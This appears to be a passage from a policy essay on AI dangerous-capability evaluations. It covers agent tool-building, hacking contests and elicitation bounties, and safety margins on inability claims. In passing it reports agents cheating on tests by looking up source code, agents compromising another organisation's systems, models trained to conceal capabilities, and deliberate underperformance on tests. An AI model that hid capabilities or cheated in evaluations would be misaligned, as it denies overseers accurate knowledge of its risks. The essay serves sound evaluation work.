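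Agents may also build the wrong tools. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models a series of 60 maths problems of eight types and let them write only three reusable programs. Three of the types came up often and the other five rarely, so the best strategy was to wait and see which ones recurred. In an equivalent game with coloured balls, four leading models mostly did this, and only 4% to 28% of their choices were of something they were seeing for the first time. When they had to write real programs, the figure was 88% to 100%. These are toy problems and the limit of three tools is artificial, but the results show that a model that can write a useful tool may still write a different one, though an attacker who knows which tool is needed can ask for it.

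Attackers can also keep a tool once it works. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents in *Live-SWE-agent* mainly reuse their tools in later steps of the same task. If every test run starts from scratch, the agent has to rebuild each tool and has little time to fix its faults. That matters because a newly generated tool is "often a brittle script, not a reliable function", according to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025). An attacker can repair the script over several weeks and use it on every target.

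Some tests also leave out the internet connection that the objection assumes. Yang and colleagues blocked it because agents cheated. When they allowed it in a separate trial with four models, AI judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the tasks for three of them, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code, as a sensible attacker would. Another reason to isolate hacking tests is the risk to outside systems. OpenAI says that agents running ExploitGym compromised systems belonging to another organisation. Evaluators could instead provide an offline copy of public software collections, but that would still be a fixed list, though a very long one.

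### What an agent cannot write for itself

Even with an unlimited budget, an agent with a command line can't build everything an attacker might have. Private data is the clearest example, since no amount of programming will reproduce a government's secret collection of software flaws or an espionage group's stolen records. A strong model may not need the secret collection, because it can find flaws itself, as Mythos Preview did. But finding a flaw uses part of the budget, and an attacker who already has one can use that part for something else.

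Licensed software is less of an obstacle, because an agent can often find a free alternative or write the one function it needs. ProgramBench suggests it would be much harder for an agent to write a complete copy of a large commercial program. Evaluators can usually buy the licence anyway, as long as they know the program matters.

Large scientific models, such as those that predict how proteins behave, may have short code, but their abilities come from training on large amounts of data with a lot of computing power. An agent could write the training code in an afternoon and still lack the data and the processors. If the trained model is public, the agent can download it, but the test computer must be powerful enough to run it. If a company or a state keeps the model private, a general-purpose test setup will not include it.

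An agent can write a program to control a laboratory instrument, but it can't use the program to test a real sample without the instrument. The objection therefore applies much more to hacking than to chemistry and biology, where a developer has to say separately which equipment and materials its claim assumes.

Yang and colleagues faced a milder form of the same problem. They supplied images and specialised data files that a model "cannot reasonably synthesize on its own", because some tasks would have been unfair without them. If a test for dangerous capabilities leaves out such inputs, a model can fail it despite having the capability.

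### Weak models, strong models and the space between

A general-purpose setup is least informative for the models most likely to lack the dangerous capability. If a model is too weak to build tools, evaluators learn little from this setup about what it could do with tools from someone else. Models strong enough to build tools are less likely to lack the capability in the first place.

In *Live-SWE-agent*, the weak model GPT-5-Nano solved 44% of the sample of 50 bugs with a plain command line, but only 14% when the harness encouraged it to write tools. It didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Such a model depends on tools made by people or by stronger models. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave five models tools for using websites, some made by people and some by models. With tools written by GPT-5-mini, the weaker GPT-5-nano's average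 success rate on one benchmark rose from 24.4% to 28.6%. GPT-5-mini itself stayed at about 46%, and the stronger GPT-5 fell from 52.9% to 50.9%. Lou and colleagues conclude that model-written tools help reliably only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the model that wrote them.

The ability to build tools can also change after the test. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) trains models to write and use tools as a single skill, whereas earlier systems relied on prompting for this. Anyone who has a model's weights could try the same training, so a low value of p during the test may not last.

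For strong models, whether the ability to build tools implies the ability to do harm depends largely on the field. Writing a tool that finds software flaws takes much of the same skill as finding the flaws, so a model that can build good hacking tools is probably a good hacker. That inference is weaker in biology, because a model could write excellent analysis software and still choose a bad experiment. The weaknesses Anthropic cited when it placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for novel weapons were of this kind.

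A better harness might fix such weaknesses. Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the harness. Anthropic expects these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the participants. It also says that staff had worked for months on the model's errors of judgement, and that better elicitation would not generally remove these errors.

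Hacking also provides an intermediate case. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It couldn't complete another simulation involving industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. Its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, and Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound, so these failures may not mark the limit of what this capable toolmaker can do.

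In cases like this, a developer could base an inability claim on a general-purpose setup if it showed that the agent regularly builds working tools in the relevant field, and that the agent still fails once increasing its budget no longer raises its score. The claim would cover only software that the agent could have built or downloaded. The developer would need separate arguments for private data, private scientific models and equipment.

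### An experiment with self-built and expert-built tools

A developer could check how well self-built tools replace a list by comparing them with expert-built tools at the same budget. The study by Lou and colleagues comes closest to this comparison. Human-made tools raised the success rates of all five models, and took GPT-5 from 36.5% to 49.9% on the same benchmark. When GPT-5 wrote its own tools, it gained only about one point on each of the two websites tested. But the two kinds of tools came with different harnesses, and GPT-5 scored higher with no tools in one harness (52.9%) than with human-made tools in the other (49.9%). The study also didn't match budgets, and most of the model-written tools were recorded sequences of browser actions rather than programs the agent could design freely.

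A better experiment would use one model, one basic harness and a set of unpublished tasks from one field. In the first group of runs, the agent would have a command line and an offline copy of public software, and could build any tools. In the second, it would also have a toolkit that experts had made for this kind of task without seeing the tasks. In the third, it would have the command line but be told not to build reusable tools, to show whether toolmaking helped. Every run would have the same limits on time and tokens, including any spent on building tools.

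Because the experts prepare their toolkit in advance, the experiment should also give the agent a similar chance to prepare. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish the computing used to improve an agent before an attack from the computing used during it. For less than $36, they raised a small open model's success rate on InterCode-CTF by more than 40% relative to its starting point, using only the model's own attempts and feedback from the exercises. If two experts each work for 80 hours at $100 an hour, their toolkit costs $16,000, so the agent should have $16,000 of computing to build its own tools and test them on practice tasks. It should then be able to use those tools on the real tasks.

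Wei and colleagues also recommend increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score levels off. Evaluators would therefore repeat the comparison with different numbers of attempts and steps. If the experts' lead disappeared as those numbers grew, the general-purpose setup could replace a list of similar software tools for that model and field. If the lead remained, evaluators would know that self-built tools were not enough and roughly how much a missing tool might add.

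The experiment would be affordable. If the agent succeeds about 10% of the time with either toolkit, evaluators need roughly 450 independent runs with each to have an 80% chance of showing that the experts' tools raise the success rate by less than five percentage points. At $15 a run, the two groups would cost about $13,500, plus the cost of preparation.

The tasks would have to include some that the model can solve. If it failed every task with both its own tools and the experts', the comparison would not show whether its tools were as good as theirs or whether neither set was good enough. Evaluators would therefore have to use easier tasks than the dangerous one, and the developer would have to assume that if the agent's tools matched the experts' on those tasks, they would also match on the dangerous one.

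## Paying outsiders to find better toolkits

Evaluators who suspect they have missed an effective toolkit can pay other people to look for it. An elicitation bounty is a prize for outsiders who get higher performance from a model than its evaluators did. Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, proposed such bounties after entering AI agents in two hacking contests in March 2025 and inviting others to do the same.

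### How an elicitation bounty works

In the running example, the developer would name the model, publish some practice exercises, and announce its best score with its own 20 tools. Entrants would submit complete toolkits that used no more than the novice's $1,000 in model fees. The developer would run each toolkit on hidden exercises of the same kind, because an agent can do well on exercises its builder has already seen. To win, a toolkit would have to beat the developer's score by a set amount.

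The developer would also have to retest apparent winners on new exercises. If 100 entrants submitted toolkits no better than the developer's and each had a 5% chance of winning by luck, about five would appear to win.

Organisers have to decide who may enter, how long the programme runs and what it accepts. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a review of prizes for finding bias in AI systems, sets out the usual options. A programme can be public or by invitation, permanent or temporary, and narrow or broad in scope. A search for missing tools should be as open as safety allows, because the evaluators don't know whom to invite. If 100 independent entrants each had a 1% chance of finding a toolkit that the evaluators missed, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed, as with the 100 groups of attackers considered earlier. Entrants who build on the same public tools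 won't be fully independent, so the real chance would be lower.

### Two contests in 2025

Palisade held the first contest with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does). The organisers chose challenges that an agent could solve on its own computer, to make entry easy for AI teams. 403 teams registered, and 152 human teams and six AI teams solved at least one challenge. Cyber Apocalypse, an annual contest with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered teams, followed a week later.

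The table gives the number of challenges that each AI agent solved, according to Petrov and Volkov.

| Agent | Entered by | First contest (of 20) | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security startup | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | Leading AI laboratory | 19 | did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 | did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | did not enter |
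| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 | did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | did not enter | 3 |

Four of the seven agents in the first contest therefore solved 19 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that five of eight agents did, so the table may leave out one entrant. Anthropic also counts eight AI teams and says Claude came 30th overall. Petrov and Volkov list FCT in 30th place, so FCT was probably Anthropic's entry.

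CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness. Palisade used Claude Code, an off-the-shelf agent, with a prompt for this kind of contest. Claude Code solved as many challenges as CAI, but CAI finished sooner and won the tie-break.

Petrov and Volkov had tried to choose challenges so that AI would solve about half, based on React&Plan's results on older ones. The scores surprised them, and they credit the crowd. But one of the four top agents was their own, and evaluators could have reached the same score without outsiders by trying a second, widely available harness. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports similar evidence from a live contest in which four harnesses each ran with three models. With the two stronger models, general agents that could install tools as needed did much better than agents designed for hacking contests, some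 of which had fixed sets of tools. The best general agent would have come second among the human teams, for $95 in model fees. Evaluators should try the public harnesses themselves before they pay anyone to beat their score.

Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence for outside help. About two-thirds of its challenges required an agent to interact with an external machine, which Palisade's harness could not do. Of the roughly 21 challenges left, the best Palisade agent solved five. CAI solved 20 and might have solved more, since Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that they stopped their agent after three hours. An evaluator with only Palisade's three agents would have greatly underestimated what AI could do in this contest. However, the missing part was a basic connection, which a careful evaluator might have noticed without a contest.

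Entrants in both contests used different models as well as different harnesses, so the results show what AI agents could do in March 2025, but not how much of that came from the tools and how much from the models. A bounty meant to test a claim that a model lacks a capability would have to give every entrant that model.

### Who entered, and for how much

The bounties totalled $7,500. CAI won $750 for leading the AI teams in the first contest, or $1.50 for each hour its makers had spent on the harness. At $100 an hour, the same work would have cost $50,000. The organisers paid so little because the startup had already built the harness for its own purposes.

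Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that specialise in AI for hacking, and none accepted. Most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov had expected the startups to want the publicity, and suggest that these companies either had no need to prove themselves in public or preferred to do so through established bug bounties. They also invited three groups of researchers and two leading laboratories, and one group and one laboratory accepted. CAI's makers and three individuals came forward without an invitation. The winning agent came from an uninvited entrant, so an invitation-only contest with the same guest list would have missed it.

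Open contests also collect results from people, which evaluators need in order to interpret an AI system's score. Petrov and Volkov estimated from the Cyber Apocalypse data that agents could solve half of the challenges that took a median participant about an hour. This comparison is getting harder to make because the best human teams were already using AI in their work, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, an account of Hack The Box's 2026 contest data.

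### Later contests and bounties

Interest in these contests grew quickly. Hack The Box held another, Neurogrid, in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 AI teams attempted at least one of Neurogrid's 36 challenges. CAI won by finding 41 of the 45 hidden flags. The top three teams shared a prize of $50,000 in AI credits, according to *Neurogrid CTF* by an entrant known as 0ca (2025). 0ca came fifth with 38 flags, mostly by starting agents and urging them to try something else when they gave up.

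The UK's AI Security Institute ran the closest thing to a government elicitation bounty. In late 2024 it offered to buy or license harnesses that made agents better at planning, carrying out tasks and coding. Applicants submitted proposals first and built their harnesses if the institute approved. The institute based payment on development time as well as results. Its guide rate for successful evaluation tasks, which it was buying under the same programme, was £100 to £200 an hour. It extended the deadline because interest was higher than expected.

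Palisade's next bounty, described in *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025), asked for examples of agents pursuing unintended goals rather than demonstrations of capability. It received 295 submissions in five weeks and gave nine awards of between $250 and $1,000. Entrants had to package each test in a standard software container so that the organisers could run it themselves, and an AI judge sorted the results before people looked at them. An elicitation bounty could use the same system to check toolkits cheaply.

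AI companies spend far more on bug bounties, which pay for flaws in their products. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists programmes at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and an invitation-only one at Anthropic. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Researchers can claim such a reward for finding a way into OpenAI's systems, but a toolkit that makes an OpenAI model much better at hacking is not a flaw of this kind, even if its discovery disproves a safety claim.

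The EU's Code of Practice could encourage developers to fill this gap. In Measure 3.5, the European Commission tells developers to keep gathering information about a model's capabilities after release. Its examples include bug bounties, community-driven evaluations and public leaderboards. An elicitation bounty would combine these, but developers can choose other methods.

A permanent bounty would probably attract less attention over time. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) cites a study in which the chance of finding bugs fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the programme began. At that rate, the chance after a year is 37% of what it was after a month. New tools keep appearing, so the developer would have to renew interest with new tasks or bigger prizes.

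### What an unclaimed prize proves

If someone wins the bounty, the developer learns that its own score was too low. It's harder to say what follows if nobody wins. Let p be the chance, before the contest, that a dangerous toolkit exists. Let d be the crowd's detection rate, the chance that someone would find and submit such a toolkit if there was one. After a contest with no winner, the chance that a dangerous toolkit exists is

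p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p is 30% and d is 50%, the result is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. That is lower than 30%, but still far too high to certify that the model is incapable. Reducing the chance to 5% would require a detection rate of about 88%, and reducing it to 1% would require about 98%. A second contest with a detection rate of 50% would lower the 18% to about 10%, but only if its entrants didn't share the first group's blind spots.

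Security experts have long distrusted unclaimed prizes as evidence that a product is secure. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) criticised companies that offered money to anyone who could break their products and then treated the lack of a winner as proof of security. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL offered a prize for decoding a message. Nobody won, but the cipher was badly flawed, and cryptographers later broke it repeatedly. Schneier also pointed out that organisers don't know how much work a contest has attracted, since ten people who each spend 100 hours may all try the same things.

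Something similar happened on a small scale in Palisade's first contest, where no AI agent solved the twentieth challenge but 19 human teams solved all 20. Hack The Box suggested that the agents may have lacked the tools to inspect a program's memory while it ran or to untangle heavily disguised code, but it had not confirmed either explanation. If either is right, every AI team had left out the same kind of tool.

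### Measuring the crowd's detection rate

Gersbach and colleagues suggest planting an artificial bug in the software that a bounty covers. Their main reason is that a bug that is easy to find gives searchers a better chance of a reward, so more of them take part for the same prize money. In their model, one such bug is enough. They add that planted bugs can also show how many people are searching and how far they have got.

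Evaluators can adapt this idea to measure d. They build a toolkit that they know works, keep it secret, and announce only the score they get without it. If an entrant matches the evaluators' score with the secret toolkit, the crowd has found that toolkit or an equally good one. Entrants might doubt afterwards that the secret toolkit existed. Gersbach and colleagues solve the equivalent problem for bugs with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that the organiser can open later but can't alter, though a notary would also work.

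Evaluators can test how well outsiders find toolkits by withholding one they already know, but they have to use tasks easier than the dangerous one. If they knew a toolkit that let the model do the dangerous task, the claim that the model can't do it would already be false. They therefore have to assume that outsiders are about as good at finding toolkits for the dangerous task as for the easier ones.

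They also need several withheld toolkits. Suppose they withhold 10, each for a different set of tasks, and the crowd matches 8. The best estimate of d is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. With the same 30% prior, the chance that a dangerous toolkit remains could be from about 1% to 19%. Even if the crowd matched all 10, d could be as low as 74%, and the chance that a dangerous toolkit remains could be as high as 10%.

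The estimate will probably be too high, because evaluators can withhold only toolkits that somebody has already thought of, and these are likely to be easier to find than those nobody has thought of yet. Evaluators could reduce this bias by commissioning toolkits from independent specialists, or by using private frameworks that the developer has caught attackers running.

Another option is to hide a capability in the model itself. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to conceal a capability, then tried several methods of recovering it. Good prompts were enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task with the best-hidden capability, only fine-tuning worked. How often contestants find a hidden capability therefore depends on which methods the rules allow. If attackers may get hold of the weights, a contest limited to prompts and tools will miss some of what they could achieve.

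### Attackers who would rather keep a tool

A criminal with a toolkit that breaks into networks can use it many times, so $750 won't persuade them to hand it over. Schneier imagined offering $10,000 to the first person to steal a book from his house. A burglar might get in but decide to come back when there was something more valuable to take.

An equally good toolkit is enough, as it is under the EU's matching rule, so a bounty program doesn't have to buy the attacker's own copy. This argument is good for harnesses such as Incalmo but much weaker for toolkits that depend on private data, which no honest entrant will have.

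Larger prizes would attract more skilled people. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of Google raising its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Over the next six months, reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.67 a month, with no significant increase at two Google programmes whose rewards were unchanged. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few of them were unusually productive, and existing participants shifted to more valuable bugs. The numbers are small, and some of the newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes. If every company raised its rewards at once, each would probably gain less.

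The prize might have to be large. If 10 equally good teams would each have to do $50,000 of work and only the winner gets paid, the prize must be $500,000 for a team to break even on average. A funder could instead choose the three most promising proposals and pay $150,000 for the work. The AI Security Institute took a similar approach. But this relies on the funder's judgement of which ideas are promising, and a bounty is supposed to make up for the limits of that judgement.

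### Confidential entries and vetted entrants

A bounty could also lead someone to build a dangerous toolkit that might not otherwise exist. Publishing it would make it available to any attacker. Contest entrants often publish their methods, as 0ca did after Neurogrid.

Organisers can require entrants to submit in confidence and then release only the score, which is enough to show that an inability claim was wrong. But then outsiders can't check the result, and other developers can't test their own models with the toolkit. An independent body such as a government institute could hold the entries and share them with those developers. The EU's Code already lets a developer delay an independent evaluator's publication, normally by no more than 30 business days, but for longer if disclosure would materially increase the risk.

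Even if the work is kept secret, the entrant still has a copy, so organisers would have to vet people before the most sensitive work. Vetted entrants could also use a version of the model without safeguards, which matters because the ordinary version may score low by refusing tasks it could have done. The Code requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an existing one. It also bars developers from training on evaluators' work without permission, which might reassure a startup that doesn't want to give away its methods.

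Vetting entrants is essential in biology, where a realistic task can reveal dangerous information and a winning entry might itself be hazardous. But vetting reduces the number of entrants. If each entrant has a 1% chance of success, replacing 100 open entrants with 10 vetted ones cuts the chance that anyone finds the missing toolkit from 63% to about 10%. To restore the original odds, each vetted entrant would have to be nearly 10 times as likely to succeed. Experts with full access to the model might be that much better, but organisers would have to test this with withheld toolkits.

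Organisers could also run an open contest on harmless problems, such as predicting the properties of ordinary proteins, which might produce better ways of connecting a model to biological software. Vetted biologists could then try the winning toolkits on the sensitive tasks in private. The contest would miss most toolkits that need laboratory equipment, because few entrants have a laboratory.

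## Safety margins for tools that were not tested

A bounty that nobody wins still leaves some chance that a better toolkit exists. A developer can allow for that toolkit by adding a safety margin, m, to r, its best result with the listed tools. It can claim inability only if the total is below the capability threshold, θ:

r + m < θ.

Suppose the threshold in the running example is a success rate of 50%. The model succeeds 12% of the time with the 20 tools, and the developer allows 30 percentage points for better tools. The total is 42%, so the developer can make the claim. If the allowance were 40 points, the total would be 52% and the developer could not make the claim.

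The margin m is meant to cover only untested tools, so r should account for chance. A model that fails 60 runs in a row could still have a true success rate of almost 5%, so the developer should set r at 5% instead of zero and then add m.

Goemans and colleagues suggest a conservative capability threshold, which is equivalent to requiring r < θ − m. If the developer fixes this lower threshold before the test, it can't shrink the margin after a bad result. It should still publish m separately. Otherwise, when a model scores slightly above the lower threshold, the developer can say that the real threshold is higher, and nobody else can tell how much of the difference was meant to cover missing tools.

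### Choosing a unit

Percentage points are the simplest unit, but a gain of 10 points means different things at different scores. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.5, while going from 89% to 99% multiplies them by about 12.

Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and adding a fixed amount to them always multiplies the odds by the same factor. In the software-analysis tasks, for example, the best harness added 45 points to the weakest model's 9% and 31 points to the strongest model's 63%, but the gains in log-odds were 2.5 and 2.2. Adding 45 points to the strongest model's 63% would have predicted an impossible 108%, while adding 2.5 to its log-odds would have predicted 95%, close to the actual 94%. But a score of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, which no finite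 margin can raise. This is another reason to start from the upper limit of 5%.

A margin can also be a multiple of task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses task length in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which gives sample rules for a hypothetical developer. A model reaches one cyber threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If testing shows that a model can solve only one-hour challenges at that rate, the developer can allow for untested tools that increase this length up to eightfold. This unit is easy to understand, but evaluators need reliable human times for every exercise.

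The fourth unit is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the score of a model trained with compute C when it has an improvement such as a new tool. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the same score without the improvement. The gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

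If the margin is 20 in this unit, the developer has to ask whether a model trained with 20 times the compute would cross the threshold using the same listed tools. It usually has no such model, so it must extrapolate from smaller ones. The answer also depends on the model family, because the relationship between compute and capability varies between families.

### What past gains suggest

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published improvements of several kinds, including tools, prompts and harnesses. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers start protective measures at capability levels below those they consider hazardous.

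Davidson and colleagues' figures don't show how large the safety margin should be. Many are minimums, such as "more than 20", but a margin has to cover the largest likely gain. The gains also varied greatly between tests. One combination of cleaner training data and majority voting produced a gain of more than 6 on two science benchmarks and more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. The researchers relied on other people's experiments and had little confidence in individual estimates. They didn't know how far the gains from several improvements would add together, or how the gains would change for larger models.

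METR recommended a safety margin to cover later improvements, both by the developer before its next evaluation and by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights. METR (2024) ran preliminary experiments to estimate how much modest extra effort could add. The tests used agents built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and a mixture of moderately easy tasks. According to a summary by PulseAugur, a news aggregator, OpenAI's additional training raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to prompts and tools added less, and the gains were not statistically significant.

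This suggests a small margin might be enough once a developer has trained a model well. But METR tested only modest efforts, and a gain that is not statistically significant may still be real. In the same year, the Naptime harness produced much larger gains with GPT-4 Turbo. Results from more recent experiments also vary widely. The table converts the results of eight comparisons to log-odds.

| Change | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
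|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incalmo in place of an expert prompt, networks with any success | 7.5% | 92.5% | 85 | 5.0 |
| Naptime, buffer overflows, one attempt | 2% | 71% | 69 | 4.8 |
| Reworked plain harness, GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF | 51% | 93% | 42 | 2.6 |
| Best harness, software analysis, weakest model | 9% | 54% | 45 | 2.5 |
| Best harness, software analysis, strongest model | 63% | 94% | 31 | 2.2 |
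| Full toolkit for Windows programs, Claude Code | 32.5% | 65% | 32.5 | 1.3 |
| Interactive tools in place of a basic command line, hacking exercises | 61% | 73% | 12 | 0.5 |
| Self-written tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 software bugs | 70.6% | 75.4% | 5 | 0.2 |

The largest gain in log-odds is about 20 times the smallest. Several of these comparisons differed in more than the tools used, so they overstate what tools alone can do. Researchers are also more likely to publish improvements than failures. But the table can't include anything that attackers have achieved in secret.

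### Carrying a margin from one task to another

Results from Naptime show that a margin taken from one task can be far too small for another. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo's score on advanced memory corruption rose from 24% to 76%, which multiplied its odds of success by about 10 (a gain of 2.3 in log-odds). If an evaluator had used this gain as the margin for buffer overflows, where the model had scored 5%, the odds would have risen from 1 in 19 to 10 in 19, for a success rate of about 35%. An evaluator with a threshold of 50% would therefore have accepted the inability claim, but the model scored 100% on buffer overflows with Naptime.

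Repeated attempts account for part of the error, because the 76% and the 100% are results over 20 attempts and the 24% and the 5% are not. But the prediction also fails when the number of attempts stays the same. With 20 attempts, memory corruption rose from 42% to 76%. The same gain in log-odds would take buffer overflows from 20% to 52%, but they reached 100%. With one attempt, memory corruption rose from 32% to 36%, which predicts an increase in buffer overflows from 2% to 2.4%, but they reached 71%.

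The error is just as large in the other direction. An evaluator who applied the single-attempt gain on buffer overflows to memory corruption would have predicted 98%, but the model scored 36%. The margin would have been far too small for one task and far too large for the other, even though both involved the same model and tools and closely related flaws.

This is probably because the tools removed an obstacle that mattered much more for buffer overflows. A developer should therefore base its margin on the largest gain, rather than the average, among several tasks where the model fails for similar reasons. In biology, where there is little evidence on what new tools add, a margin borrowed from hacking tests would be a guess.

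Fine-tuning has a similar problem. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of fine-tuning "a messy empirical question". One reason is that a model may do best with strategies that differ from those in the human demonstrations it was trained on.

The best evidence for a margin would be a developer's record of how far its past tests fell short. For each earlier model, the developer would compare the original score with the best score that anyone, including bounty entrants, later achieved with the same model on the same tasks. Suppose it has such records for 19 models and sets the margin at the largest shortfall. If the new model is no more likely than the other 19 to have a large shortfall, the chance that its shortfall exceeds the margin is 1 in 20. Few developers have tested 19 comparable models, and the record would leave out gains that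 attackers kept secret. But the calculation gives a reason for choosing a particular margin.

### Whether a developer should give a number

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its High and Critical thresholds. In it, OpenAI says it tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, using the best available harnesses. Because harnesses keep improving, it still regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may get from the model later. It says it takes this uncertainty into account, but doesn't say how.

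The framework nevertheless lets OpenAI use test results to conclude that a model lacks a capability. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model scores below them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may decide that the model has not reached the capability threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI could build a margin into the indicative thresholds by setting them low, but the framework doesn't say whether it does.

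Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agrees that tests give a lower bound but replies that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". A developer can do this by adding a safety buffer, which he describes as a conservative estimate of what better elicitation, and perhaps better tests, would show. He also thinks a buffer would be better than trying to finish all testing before release, because OpenAI has rushed its tests to avoid delays.

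OpenAI could defend its approach by saying that experts who consider all the evidence may judge the uncertainty better than a formula. The Naptime example supports this, since a precise margin can be badly wrong. But outsiders can't check a judgement that OpenAI doesn't explain. Elsewhere in the same framework, OpenAI says that if a model deliberately does badly on tests, one possible response is to use "a conservative upper bound" on what it would otherwise have scored. Missing tools also lower a model's score, so they call for the same response.

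Stein-Perlman is right about inability claims. A lower bound of 12% is consistent with any true success rate from 12% to 100%, so it can't show that the rate is below 50%. The omission is more serious for hacking, because the framework's first condition for the Critical threshold refers to "a tool-augmented model". OpenAI left out that qualification when it restated the condition in its announcements about Astra.

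OpenAI has since moved some way towards a margin. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The document repeats the point about lower bounds and adds that OpenAI will "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. It gives no size or unit for these margins. Its one example is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

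In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't appear to have released a new version by early December. The announcement describes the revision as a way to bring together safeguards such as monitoring and security, and doesn't mention safety margins. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post about its safeguards from training to deployment.

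### What the EU requires

Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice makes a safety margin part of the decision on whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for limits, changes and uncertainty in three areas:

- The sources of the risk, for instance if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment itself, including under-elicitation and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
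- The safeguards, which people may get around or switch off.

A tool released after the test belongs to the first area and a tool the evaluators overlooked belongs to the second, so the measure covers both. Its reference to past accuracy also supports keeping a record of earlier shortfalls. But the Code doesn't set a number for the margin, and each developer decides what is appropriate. METR's sample framework similarly bases margins on the level of uncertainty.

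A developer could follow the Code and still leave readers unable to apply its rule. OpenAI's document refers to a margin without stating m, and it defines one risk tier for biology partly by whether the model gives novices "meaningful" help. Nobody can add 30 percentage points to a test score and compare the total with a threshold that has no score. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found this problem across the industry when they scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used subjective words such as "severe". The review covered the companies' written frameworks, not their practices, and it predates OpenAI's May document.

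A useful report would state the threshold as a score on named tasks. It would also give the best result, the margin and its unit, and the past gains used to set the margin. Readers who disagreed with the margin could then substitute their own.

### The cost of a large margin

Suppose a cautious developer adopts a margin of 5.0 in log-odds, roughly the gain from Incalmo. With a threshold of 50%, the model's measured success rate must be below about 0.7%. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes about 450 failures in a row, which would cost less than $7,000 at $15 a run. A margin of 2.3 would require a rate below 9%, and 32 failures in a row would be enough.

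A 50% threshold is lenient, though, because a novice with $1,000 can afford 66 attempts. If the threshold is 5%, the larger margin requires more than 8,400 failures in a row, which would cost about $127,000 per task. A large developer could afford this, but it would be harder to meet the requirement that the model be almost completely incapable, since even one success in every 1,000 attempts would be too many.

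Capable models can't meet such a standard on tasks like those in the table. A model that already solves 60% of a set of exercises is above a 50% threshold before the developer adds anything. The developer could choose harder exercises, but they would have to represent the harm well enough for failure to be meaningful. The developer might also be tempted to choose a margin the model can satisfy, so it should fix the margin before testing.

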